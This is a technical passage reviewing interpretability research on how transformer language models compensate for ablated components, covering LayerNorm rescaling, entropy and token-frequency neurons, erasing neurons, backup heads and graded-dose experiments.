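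The first term is the effect of the new scale on the logit that already existed. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, also adjusted to the new scale. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

The second factor is the logit that remains after the direct loss. In the example above, it was 11 and the first factor was 0.043. If the stream shrinks, *S*/*S*′ is above 1 and a positive remaining logit grows. Since logits are usually much larger than the direct effect of one head, a small change in scale can restore a good part of the loss. For instance, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a lead of 10 logits. Rushing and Nanda first shift the logits so that their average is zero, because otherwise this measure of repair would depend on an arbitrary constant.

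The stream usually shrinks because components tend to agree. If a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably promote it too, and their outputs partly point the same way. Let *C* be the head's output and *q* the rest of the stream. The squared size is

‖*q*‖² + 2 *q* · *C* + ‖*C*‖²

Zero ablation removes both terms that contain *C*. Resample ablation inserts an output from another text, which may be just as large, so the last term may stay about the same. But this output is unlikely to align with the rest of the stream, so the middle term usually shrinks.

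Rushing and Nanda checked this on head L11H2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of a million tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect clearly, so ablating other heads may lower the scale less often. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of one last-layer head changed the scale much more than the other two methods, while for another head all three methods gave similar results.

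Zero ablation can raise the correct logit even when the deleted head had a positive direct effect. This happened with another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where only the LayerNorm could have caused the increase. Deleting a head's output can shrink the residual stream by about 5%. The LayerNorm would then raise a remaining logit of 11 by about 0.58, which is more than many heads contribute. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed.

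This passive repair doesn't depend on entropy neurons or any other component that restrains confidence. It would occur even in a poorly calibrated model, as long as the ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream. Calibration pressure therefore cannot explain it, though it might explain release.

### What the 30% estimate includes

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the LayerNorm restores 30% of a head's direct effect, but this figure depends on clipping extreme values, as explained earlier. It is also unclear how much of the 30% is passive.

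To obtain the estimate, they summed the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, keeping the LayerNorm scale at its original value. They subtracted this sum from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to LayerNorm. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect before or after an ablation, so even a large change in its activation adds almost nothing to the MLP term, and its influence on the scale ends up in the remainder. The "LayerNorm" share therefore includes both the passive effect of the missing head on the scale and any change in the scale caused by entropy neurons.

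It also includes every other change in the size of the stream. For example, a later head that responds to the ablation by writing more makes the stream larger and reduces the LayerNorm term, even if the head's own direct effect increases. The remainder could be small because the scale changed little or because several changes cancelled out.

The effect is purely passive for last-layer heads in Pythia, but in GPT-2 the last MLP can respond even to these heads, so the two effects mix at every layer. Rushing and Nanda isolated the passive part by ablating a head, holding all later components at their original outputs and letting only the LayerNorm scale change. This restored a substantial part of the lost logit, but they give no percentage to subtract from the 30%.

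Rushing and Nanda did not examine entropy neurons separately, and Stolfo and colleagues did not calculate self-repair. Together, their results make it plausible that entropy neurons contribute to self-repair, but they do not show how much. To measure this, researchers would have to repeat an ablation while holding the entropy neurons at their original activations.

### Models without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm from a model should disable both effects. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying scale with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies for equally long with LayerNorm intact. On a filtered version of the Pile, the models without LayerNorm had a loss about 0.03 to 0.10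 nats higher than the best comparison model of the same size.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three top entropy neurons in every version of GPT-2 medium, with large weights and a low LogitVar in each. Ablating all three together in the original model lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned control and absent in the model without LayerNorm, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than holding the scale fixed for a single measurement, because the neurons had no effect even after the rest of the model had adapted.

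GPT-2 medium also became more confident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a typo for 0.019, because the reported confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.

The entropy neurons do not account for all of this change. In the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 small, ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy to about 2.785, the same level as in the model without LayerNorm. The losses of this ablated model and the model without LayerNorm still differed by about 0.06 nats, so Baroni and colleagues conclude that something else contributes to the overconfidence. Fine-tuning can also lower the entropy with LayerNorm left in place. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.358 in the control, but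 only to 2.381 in the model without LayerNorm, whose calibration error was only 0.003 higher than the original model's.

In the same study, Baroni and colleagues made another estimate of the passive effect by measuring in two ways what each head of GPT-2 small contributes to the correct logit. They first calculated the head's direct effect with the original scale. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the scale and recorded how far the logit fell. The difference is exactly the passive repair that would follow a zero ablation if all later components stayed the same.

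In the original model, the average size of this difference was 49% of the average size of the second measurement, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Unlike the 30% estimate, this figure covers all tokens and needs no clipping. But it ignores the sign of each difference, so it includes cases where the new scale worsens the damage as well as those where it helps. It shows that the final LayerNorm often changes a head's measured contribution considerably, but it doesn't measure the share of damage that LayerNorm repairs.

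Without LayerNorm, the difference is zero because a fixed scale does not change when a head is removed. The comparison covers only the direct path from a head to the output, so it does not measure how strongly later heads and MLPs compensate in these models. Ablating the same heads in a model without LayerNorm and in its fine-tuned control would show how much self-repair depends on the changing scale. The result would still combine passive repair with release by entropy neurons, and it could include differences in how the two models adapted during fine-tuning.

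## Token-frequency neurons and erasing neurons

When an entropy neuron reduces a model's confidence, it moves the prediction towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Even without any context, a uniform distribution is a poor prediction, because "the" is far more common than most tokens. Token-frequency neurons instead change how heavily the prediction is weighted towards common tokens. Erasing neurons lower the logits of particular tokens after an earlier component has raised them. Researchers have measured erasing neurons repairing ablations, but the role of token-frequency neurons in self-repair is still theoretical.

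### Falling back on token frequencies

Suppose a model had to make the same prediction at every position. If token *t* makes up a fraction *f*ₜ of the text and the model gives it probability *q*ₜ, the average loss is −Σ *f*ₜ ln *q*ₜ, which is lowest when *q*ₜ = *f*ₜ for every token. The best prediction without context is therefore the token frequencies, and a model that gets little information from the context should stay close to them.

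Stolfo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Pythia-410M because its training text is public, so they could count its tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, they compared the entropy of the model's output with its KL divergence from the token frequencies. The divergence tended to be smaller when the model was less confident. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a confident prediction gives almost no probability to most of the common tokens, which makes the divergence large. A model that fell back on a uniform distribution could show the same correlation.

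To test individual neurons, they defined a frequency direction. It has one entry per token in the vocabulary, the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average logarithm over all *V* tokens:

φₜ = ln *f*ₜ − (1/*V*) Σᵤ ln *f*ᵤ

If a model's logits equaled φ, the softmax would return the token frequencies. Adding a small multiple of φ to the logits favors common tokens, and subtracting it favors rare ones. For example, if one token is 100 times as common as another, their entries in φ differ by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so adding 0.1φ raises the common token's logit by 0.46 relative to the rare token's.

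### A test that holds the frequency direction fixed

Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron in the last layer and measured the average absolute change in the loss. They then repeated the measurement after undoing the part of the change that lay along φ. If *l* is the list of logits before the ablation and *l*′ the list after it, the corrected logits are

*l*′ + [(*l* · φ − *l*′ · φ) / ‖φ‖²] φ

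This correction preserves the neuron's effects in other directions. Because the second measurement holds the frequency direction fixed, one minus the ratio of the second measurement to the first gives the fraction of the effect that depends on that direction. The test for entropy neurons uses the same calculation for the quantity it holds fixed.

Some neurons in Pythia-410M lost much of their effect under this correction. Ablating them also changed the prediction's divergence from the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. An entropy neuron can change this divergence just by making the prediction flatter, so a change in divergence is not enough to identify a token-frequency neuron.

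The same test found such neurons in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small, where the frequency direction accounted for up to about 60% of their effect. GPT-2's training text is not public, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. In Pythia-1B, the token-frequency neurons again changed the divergence about as much as the entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 small, the entropy neurons changed it much more than the token-frequency neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons may matter more for regulating that model's output. Pythia is therefore a better choice than GPT-2 small for testing whether token-frequency neurons contribute to self-repair.

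Both models also contain neurons whose effect grew when the researchers held the frequency direction fixed. The effect of these neurons' output along φ partly cancels the effect of their output in other directions.

### Why neuron 23.417 lowers common tokens

The output weights of neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, even though the neuron moves the output towards the token frequencies.

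For example, suppose there are only two tokens, which make up 80% and 20% of the text, but the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Lowering the common token's logit by 0.81 restores the 80/20 split. It also raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50 nats, so the model becomes less confident as it moves towards the token frequencies.

With a full vocabulary, the condition is similar. When a neuron adds a small multiple *c* of φ to the logits, the divergence from the token frequencies changes at the rate

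(average φ under the model's prediction) − (average φ under the token frequencies)

If the model assigns more probability to common tokens than their overall frequencies would suggest, this rate is positive, and subtracting φ brings the output closer to those frequencies. If the model confidently predicts a rare name, subtracting φ moves the output further from them. A neuron with fixed weights can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts.

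Stolfo and colleagues conclude from the sign that the model is, on average, biased towards common tokens. This may be true, but the sign doesn't prove it. A model with no average bias would still lean towards common tokens in some contexts and rare ones in others, and the neuron could be most active where the model leans towards common tokens. Also, the plot of the neuron's effect on entropy and divergence includes only tokens that the model predicted correctly, which are probably more common than average.

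There is some independent reason to expect a model to give common tokens too much probability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Pinto and others that weight decay disproportionately harms rare tokens, although the average training loss does not reveal it. A neuron like 23.417 could correct some of the resulting error.

On the correct predictions in the plot, the neuron generally raises the entropy, making the model less confident, and ablating it lowers the loss.

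### The opposite effect on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues also ran their repeated-text experiment on six token-frequency neurons of Pythia-410M. Four, including 23.417, became substantially more active in the second copy of each passage. Clipping 23.417 and two of the others, 23.3412 and 23.87, to their usual level raised the entropy more than clipping random neurons did, so these neurons make the model more confident on repeated text.

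For neuron 23.417, this reverses the effect in the earlier plot. Clipping the neuron raised the loss somewhat on tokens the model predicted well and reduced it by more on tokens the model predicted badly. Clipping entropy neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 small has the opposite effect.

The neuron's fixed weights may explain the reversal. Subtracting φ raises the entropy if the model's most likely tokens are more common than the alternatives, and lowers it if they are rarer. If the model gives a copied name 90% probability and a word 100 times as common 10%, subtracting 0.1φ raises the name's probability to about 93%. If the common word had the 90% instead, the same change would lower its probability to about 85%. Repeated passages contain many names and other rare words that the model can copy confidently, so lowering the probability of more common alternatives would make it more confident. Stolfo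 and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by separating copied tokens by frequency.

Such a push could be useful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a 2025 finding by Niu and others that induction heads copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones. But the push means that neuron 23.417 does not always restrain confidence, and that a fall in its activity would not always release suppression.

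### Which tokens a token-frequency neuron could help

A token-frequency neuron could repair an ablation only if its activation changed in response and the change favored the correct token. Suppose a neuron like 23.417 normally subtracts 0.10φ from the logits, and ablating another component halves its activation, so it subtracts only 0.05φ. Each token's logit then changes by 0.05φₜ, which raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare tokens, whichever token the ablated component had supported. If the neuron became more active instead, the logits of rare tokens would rise.

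The usual measure of self-repair can be misleading here. The average in φ counts each vocabulary token once. Most of these tokens are rare, so most words in running text have a positive φₜ. Suppose the average logarithm corresponds to a frequency of one in a million. A content word with a frequency of one in 20,000 then has φₜ ≈ 3.9, and a function word that makes up 4% of the text has φₜ ≈ 10.6. When the neuron's activation halves, the content word's logit rises by 0.20 and the function word's by 0.53.

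If the content word is correct, the formula that Rushing and Nanda use would give 0.20 logits of self-repair. Yet the content word's logit has fallen by 0.33 relative to the function word's, and the loss may well have increased. A small reduction in the suppression of common tokens lowers the loss only if the correct token's φₜ is higher than the average φ under the model's prediction, meaning that the correct token is more common than that average.

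Token-frequency neurons should contribute little to the logit difference on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Their effect on it depends on the difference between the two names' entries in φ, which is small if the names are about equally common. If each name is also the right answer as often as the wrong one across the prompts, the effects largely cancel on average.

No published study seems to have measured what share of self-repair comes from token-frequency neurons. It is also unclear whether these neurons' activations depend on the heads that researchers usually ablate. The neurons become more active on repeated text, but Stolfo and colleagues disabled induction heads only to study entropy neurons.

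The missing experiment would be simple to run in Pythia-410M. Researchers would ablate a head below the last layer twice, first letting everything downstream respond and then holding the token-frequency neurons at their original activations. Only the final LayerNorm comes after these neurons, so the difference between the two runs would give their contribution. Holding fixed only the part of their output along φ would show how much of that contribution comes from token frequencies. The results should include the loss as well as the correct token's logit, and should separate common correct tokens from rare ones, because gains on common tokens could otherwise hide harm to rare ones.

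### Erasing layers in the Hydra effect study

The first evidence for erasing neurons came from experiments on whole layers. In the Hydra effect study, McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model built and trained in the same way as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, which are factual statements with the last part missing. One prompt, about Honus Wagner, ends with "professionally plays the sport of", and the correct continuation is "baseball".

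For each prompt, they calculated how much each attention and MLP layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's most likely token. They then resample-ablated one layer at a time, using its outputs on 15 other prompts, and recalculated the contributions. This shows which later layers respond and in which direction.

Two responses to the ablation stood out. First, in the examples McGrath and colleagues plot, a single later attention layer contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Second, late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

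They use a small model to distinguish erasure from backup. Let *x* be what an early component contributes, *g* what a later component adds in response, and *y* = *x* + *g* the total. If *g* = −*x*, the later component erases the contribution completely, and *y* is zero both before and after the early component fails. If the later component is a backup, *g* is zero while the early component works and supplies the missing *x* when it fails, so *y* keeps its original value. Ablating the early component leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, but only the backup replaces a contribution that was reaching the output.

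To measure both responses together, they added up the changes in the direct contributions of all layers after the ablated one. The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect, as expected if the MLP layers cancel a fixed fraction of what they receive. On average, it was incomplete for every attention layer after the thirteenth.

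The 70% figure includes both erasure and the Hydra effect, and their balance changes with depth. When the researchers ablated early layers, later attention layers supplied much of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was more predictive, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from erasing MLPs. At that layer, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how well the size of the damage predicted the size of the response, not how much of the damage the model repaired.

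Layer 23 is therefore one of the clearest cases where nearly all the measured compensation comes from weaker suppression, though only for the token the model already favored.

### From layers to neurons

Rushing and Nanda asked which neurons inside an MLP layer are responsible for self-repair. They count a neuron as erasing only if it lowers a logit in response to the component that raised it. If ablating that component makes the neuron lower the logit less, they call the change anti-erasure. In copy-suppression terms, anti-erasure is release by an MLP neuron.

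Their main example is head L10H11 of Pythia-160M, which writes to the residual stream just before the last layer. They resample-ablated it on text from the Pile and kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron with the largest repair. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, often strongly, so measuring only the whole layer's effect would have missed the suppression inside it.

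This experiment covers only the tokens with the most repair and, on each, the neuron that repairs most. It therefore shows that anti-erasure occurs, but not how much of the repair on ordinary tokens comes from it.

In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda ranked tokens by the ablated head's direct effect and again kept the top 2%. They tested one late head in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B. A few neurons often repaired a noticeable part of the damage. On more than 40% of the tokens in Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest repair, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's direct effect. This top neuron was chosen separately for each token, so it can differ between tokens.

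The neurons that repair head L10H11 differ between prompts. On the tokens where the head received the most repair, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors more than 16% of the time. Ten neurons chosen at random from the 3,072 would include any given one about 0.3% of the time, so some neurons recur far more often than chance, but none repairs this head in general. Within a single prompt, the same neurons often contribute to repair on several tokens.

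These results are hard to turn into a share of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda report that a few top neurons often accounted for most of the layer's total repair. But about 40% of the neurons in a layer changed by small amounts that mattered when added together, and many of these changes cancelled out. The top neurons' repair can therefore exceed the layer's net repair, or even the head's whole direct effect. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired the most accounted for only about half of the total absolute change in the layer. The researchers decided against a summary percentage because small changes to the experiment could have altered it considerably.

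Some repairing neurons are not erasing neurons. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired the most usually lowered the correct logit before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron lowered it on average. The other leading neurons typically did not suppress the answer before the ablation, so most of their repair must have come from new or stronger support. The experiment tested only one head per model, which is too few to show whether larger models rely less on anti-erasure.

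### Do erasing neurons regulate confidence?

An erasing neuron lowers the logit of a token that an earlier component has promoted, which makes the model less confident if that token is the most likely one. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether erasure recalibrates predictions, because they tracked only the most likely token. Lowering that token's logit could correct overconfidence, but it could also make a well-calibrated prediction underconfident.

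In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe neurons that may do the same job. They studied versions of GPT-2 trained from five random starting points and multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it affects. Many late neurons change the logits of one coherent group of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. Prediction neurons raise the group's logits, and suppression neurons lower them. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 medium lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

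Prediction neurons become more common with each layer from about the middle of GPT-2 medium, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them near the end. All five versions of the model show this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it does not depend on GPT-2's shared embedding matrix. Because suppression neurons are concentrated near the end, they could respond to predictions made in earlier layers.

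Suppression neurons are also much more active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just before a year. This lowers the probability of the correct token, but it makes sense if the neuron is active whenever a year is plausible and the earlier layers make years too likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons for the same group work as an ensemble, in which each neuron makes partly independent errors in detecting whether a token from that group comes next, and the combined output is more accurate and better calibrated than that of any single neuron.

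On this account, a suppression neuron regulates confidence only within its own group of tokens. An entropy neuron, by contrast, can flatten any prediction, and a copy-suppression head can make almost any token that has already appeared in the text less likely. A model would need many suppression neurons to cover its vocabulary, which would explain why the neurons that contribute most to self-repair in Pythia-160M change from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda propose this link, but they did not check whether their erasing neurons suppress coherent groups of tokens.

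The two definitions need not pick out the same neurons. Gurnee and colleagues classify a neuron by its output weights, while erasure depends on how the neuron responds to another component on a particular token. Some neurons promote about half of the vocabulary and suppress the rest, so they could erase one token and support the next. Conversely, a suppression neuron that responds to evidence for a year only from the surrounding words would show no anti-erasure when researchers ablate a head that promotes years.

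Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether suppression neurons improve calibration. Ablating the neurons that lower the probability of years would test this directly. If the model then gave years a higher probability than their actual frequency in those contexts, the neurons had been correcting overconfidence. If its probabilities for years became more accurate, the neurons had been lowering them without improving calibration.

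## Standing opposition or a response to damage

Components that compensate for an ablation may always oppose the signal in the intact model, with their opposition falling when the signal is removed. Or they may do little in the intact model and start compensating only when the signal is missing. Weakening the signal without removing it could help distinguish these explanations. A component that always responds to the signal should change gradually as it weakens, while one that compensates only for its loss could stay at its usual level until the signal is nearly gone.

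Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal in steps and concluded that self-repair has one explanation, a fixed sensitivity to upstream signals that exists before any ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead describes backups that are dormant until part of the model fails, although the two accounts overlap more than their wording suggests.

### A signal at graded strengths

Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) classify short statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They scored each statement by a margin, which is the average logit of the correct verdict's spellings minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's spellings.

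In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons. Reversing the core's signal removes 53 to 57% of the margin. To vary the signal, they set a core neuron's activation to

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2) Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's. The number λ is the dose. At +1 the neuron keeps its intact activation. At 0 it takes the midpoint, which is the same for both statements and so carries no information about which one is true. At −1 it takes the partner's activation and signals the wrong verdict. For example, if a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the doses +1, 0 and −1 on the true statement correspond to activations of 6, 4 and 2.

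An ordinary ablation also falls on this scale, but its position depends on the data. Setting the example neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past full reversal, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the neuron's signal. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but it can be far from neutral on individual pairs.

Next they measured how later parts of the model respond. A direction here is any part that writes a fixed vector multiplied by a varying activation, such as an MLP neuron or one output channel of an attention head. They held the core at a given dose and replaced a direction's activation with its activation on the partner statement. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution, *E*. The partner run receives the same dose, so its core neuron lies equally far from the midpoint on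 the other side. Unlike a direct effect, *E* includes the direction's effects through later components.

Between +1 and −1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line, which Ahmad and colleagues call the affine law:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the contribution that remains at the neutral dose, when the core no longer distinguishes the two statements. The slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core. A direction with a positive slope is a relay. It helps pass on the core's signal, so it contributes less as that signal weakens. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the signal weakens.

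### How a counterweight comes to support the answer

A counterweight pushes against whatever the core signals. On a true statement, the intact core signals "true" and the counterweight pushes towards "false". If a researcher reverses the core so that it signals "false", the counterweight pushes towards "true", the right answer. It then looks like a backup, although it still responds to the core in the same way.

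The table shows the contribution, in logits, of one strong counterweight neuron per model, calculated from the fitted lines. The last column gives the share of the neuron's suppression that disappears between the intact and neutral doses.

| Model and neuron | Intact (+1) | Neutral (0) | Reversed (−1) | Released at neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, L23.n8972 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 | 68% |
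| Gemma, L38.n7088 | −0.848 | −0.195 | +0.458 | 77% |
| Qwen, L27.n13033 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 | 39% |
| Mistral, L31.n8773 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 | 50% |

All four neurons still suppress the answer at the neutral dose, so removing the core's signal eliminates only part of their suppression. The rest depends on information that reaches them by other routes. The neurons also differ greatly in importance. The Llama neuron's suppression is about 1% of that model's average margin of 3.9 logits, while the Qwen neuron's is nearly a third of its model's 9.4-logit margin.

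Ahmad and colleagues also report much larger swings. The Qwen neuron's summed contribution on true and false statements goes from −5.7 to +8.7 logits, but this requires doses down to −7, far outside the core's activations on natural statements. An ordinary ablation could not produce this swing, because a fixed replacement gives the core the same value on both statements, which can remove the difference between them but not reverse it. Under ablation, a counterweight therefore moves towards its intercept, and it ends up supporting the answer only if the intercept is positive.

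### How well a straight line fits

Of the 81 directions the core can influence, 68 have a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven have slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The held-out *R*², the share of the variation that the lines predict, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. The lines would fit much worse if a direction's contribution stayed flat until the signal was almost gone and then rose sharply.

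This test can't show that the response is exactly straight, because the half doses lie between the fitted ones and any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had only about a sixth of the line's squared error, but the curvature is small, and allowing for it typically changes γ by less than 3%. Past full reversal, most responses level off and the line no longer applies. The average over several hundred statements could also look smooth even if each statement had its own sharp threshold at a different dose.

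A fixed sensitivity should be detectable in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes aligns with the vectors that each later direction reads. Directions with closer alignment tend to have steeper slopes (the rank correlation is between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model). The alignment does not predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

The same main counterweights respond in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create the response. This makes the result more relevant to GPT-2 and Pythia, which were not instruction-tuned. In the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the responding directions restored 11 to 27% of the margin that the intervention removed, compared with 6 to 11% after tuning.

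### Backup heads among the counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on components they had not chosen themselves, using the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small. Their core was two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and they used 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except that the two names were swapped. Ten heads of the circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where the core can influence them. Seven of the ten follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. The copy-suppression head L10H7 has the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest is −0.13.

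Ahmad and colleagues label five of the seven counterweights as backup heads: 10.2, 10.10, 11.2, 11.6 and 11.9. The other two counterweights are L10H7 and the name mover 10.0. All five backup heads except 11.6 are on Wang and colleagues' original list of eight, so four of the original eight follow the law. Of the other four on that list, 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, and the remaining two are in layer 9, where the core cannot affect them.

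The definition of a counterweight depends only on the slope, so these backup heads need not suppress the answer in the intact model, despite the name. A head that adds 0.1 logits in the intact model and 0.2 at the neutral dose has a slope of −0.1, which makes it a counterweight even though it supports the answer throughout. For example, on the true-or-false task, one direction in Mistral's head L22H20 adds about 0.22 logits when the core is intact and 0.30 at the neutral dose.

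Ahmad and colleagues list slopes for the IOI heads but not their resting contributions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* partly fills this gap by reporting direct contributions, which show that the eight backup heads, as a group, already support the answer in the intact model. The name movers therefore limit how much support these heads give. When the name movers fail, the backup heads can add more support, which is different from ceasing to suppress the answer.

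The calibration account explains why a model would contain components that lower an overconfident prediction. It does not directly explain why a model would contain a head that raises the correct answer, and raises it less when an earlier head has already done so. Both kinds of component respond to the signal in a fixed, graded way, but only the first kind is already suppressing the prediction before any damage, and so can compensate by suppressing it less.

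The weights also suggest that the signal reaches the IOI heads through their queries. Alignment between what the name movers write and what a later head's queries read has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of that head's slope. For keys and values, the correlation is weakly negative and not significant. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers influence where later heads attend.

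L11H10, the other negative head, was an exception at first because its contribution fell and then rose as the signal weakened. When Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the core and controlled it as well, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope steepened almost fourfold, from −0.07 to −0.27. L10H7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached L11H10. This result supports the earlier inference that release in L10H7 leaves L11H10 with more to suppress.

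The count of seven is less robust than L10H7's lead. If the fit leaves out the intact dose, two reachable heads no longer pass the test, and one head that the core cannot influence passes. With different reference values, all ten reachable heads pass.

### Does one mechanism explain self-repair?

Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for the variation between tokens that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt any simple rule. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the substitute text. If that text comes from the same task, the dose may be close to +1, which changes almost nothing, or close to −1, which reverses the signal. A component with a constant slope would then appear to repair a lot on one token and nothing on the next. This probably accounts for some of the variation, but Rushing and Nanda measured it on ordinary text, while the dose experiments cover only two narrow tasks.

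The choice of directions also limits the claim. Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights for directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", and tested those. They acknowledge that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. The sample excludes any direction that compensates but doesn't have such words among its strongest outputs. The results therefore show that many recognizable directions follow the law, but they don't establish what fraction of all compensation comes from directions that follow it.

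Resting contributions and slopes are also linked by construction. At the intact dose λ is 1, so the resting contribution equals own + γ. A steep negative slope lowers this sum, so strong counterweights are likely to oppose the answer at rest. The same link affects the evidence from the weights, because alignment with the core predicts the size of the resting contribution about as well as it predicts the slope. When the researchers fitted the slopes without the intact dose, the correlations with alignment were still 0.43 to 0.83. They conclude only that the weights indicate how strongly a direction is coupled to the core, not that the weights encode the slope separately.

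Ahmad and colleagues found that a change in the final normalization scale, the clearest candidate for a second mechanism, could explain at most 4.5% of the response in three strong counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. That maximum came from the Qwen neuron at the most extreme dose, where the new scale multiplied direct contributions by 0.89. This would raise a resting contribution of −2.86 logits by about 0.31, but the actual rise was 6.94. Within the natural range of doses, the change in scale could explain at most 0.6% of the response. The neurons' contributions also went from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause.

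These figures differ from the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda attribute to LayerNorm, but the two studies measured the effects of different interventions. Deleting a head usually shrinks the final residual stream. Swapping a core neuron's activation for its partner's removes nothing, and at larger doses the neuron writes a larger vector than it originally did. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew as the dose moved further from the intact value, so normalization reduced the contributions.

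The scores also differ, since rescaling changes a margin between two sets of tokens much less than it changes a single token's logit. The denominators differ too, because the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution, while the 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect on selected tokens. When rescaling raises the rest of the answer's logit, the increase counts towards the 30% but is not part of any counterweight's response.

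Ahmad and colleagues accept that their audit does not apply to deletion, where they would still hold the scale fixed. Passive repair by LayerNorm therefore remains a separate mechanism, since it needs no later component with a slope. They also do not rule out components that are not coupled to the signal in the intact model and start to respond only after an ablation. The claim of a single rule is best read as applying only to the directions and heads they tested.

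### Components that matter only after the damage

*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides a method for finding backups that an intact model may conceal. The user chooses a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers. For every other component *u*, the method measures the effect of ablating *u* twice, once with *S* working and once with *S* removed. The score is

score(*u*) = (effect size of ablating *u* without *S*) − (effect size of ablating *u* with *S*)

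where the effect size is a squared change in the logits, weighted so that likely tokens count most. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

The same paper includes a proof that both measurements are necessary. Suppose the answer's logit contains the term *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is 1 if the primary set works and *b* is 1 if the backup works. Ablating the backup changes nothing while *q* is 1, but the backup supplies the whole term once *q* is 0. Measuring each component separately in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish this backup from a component that never matters.

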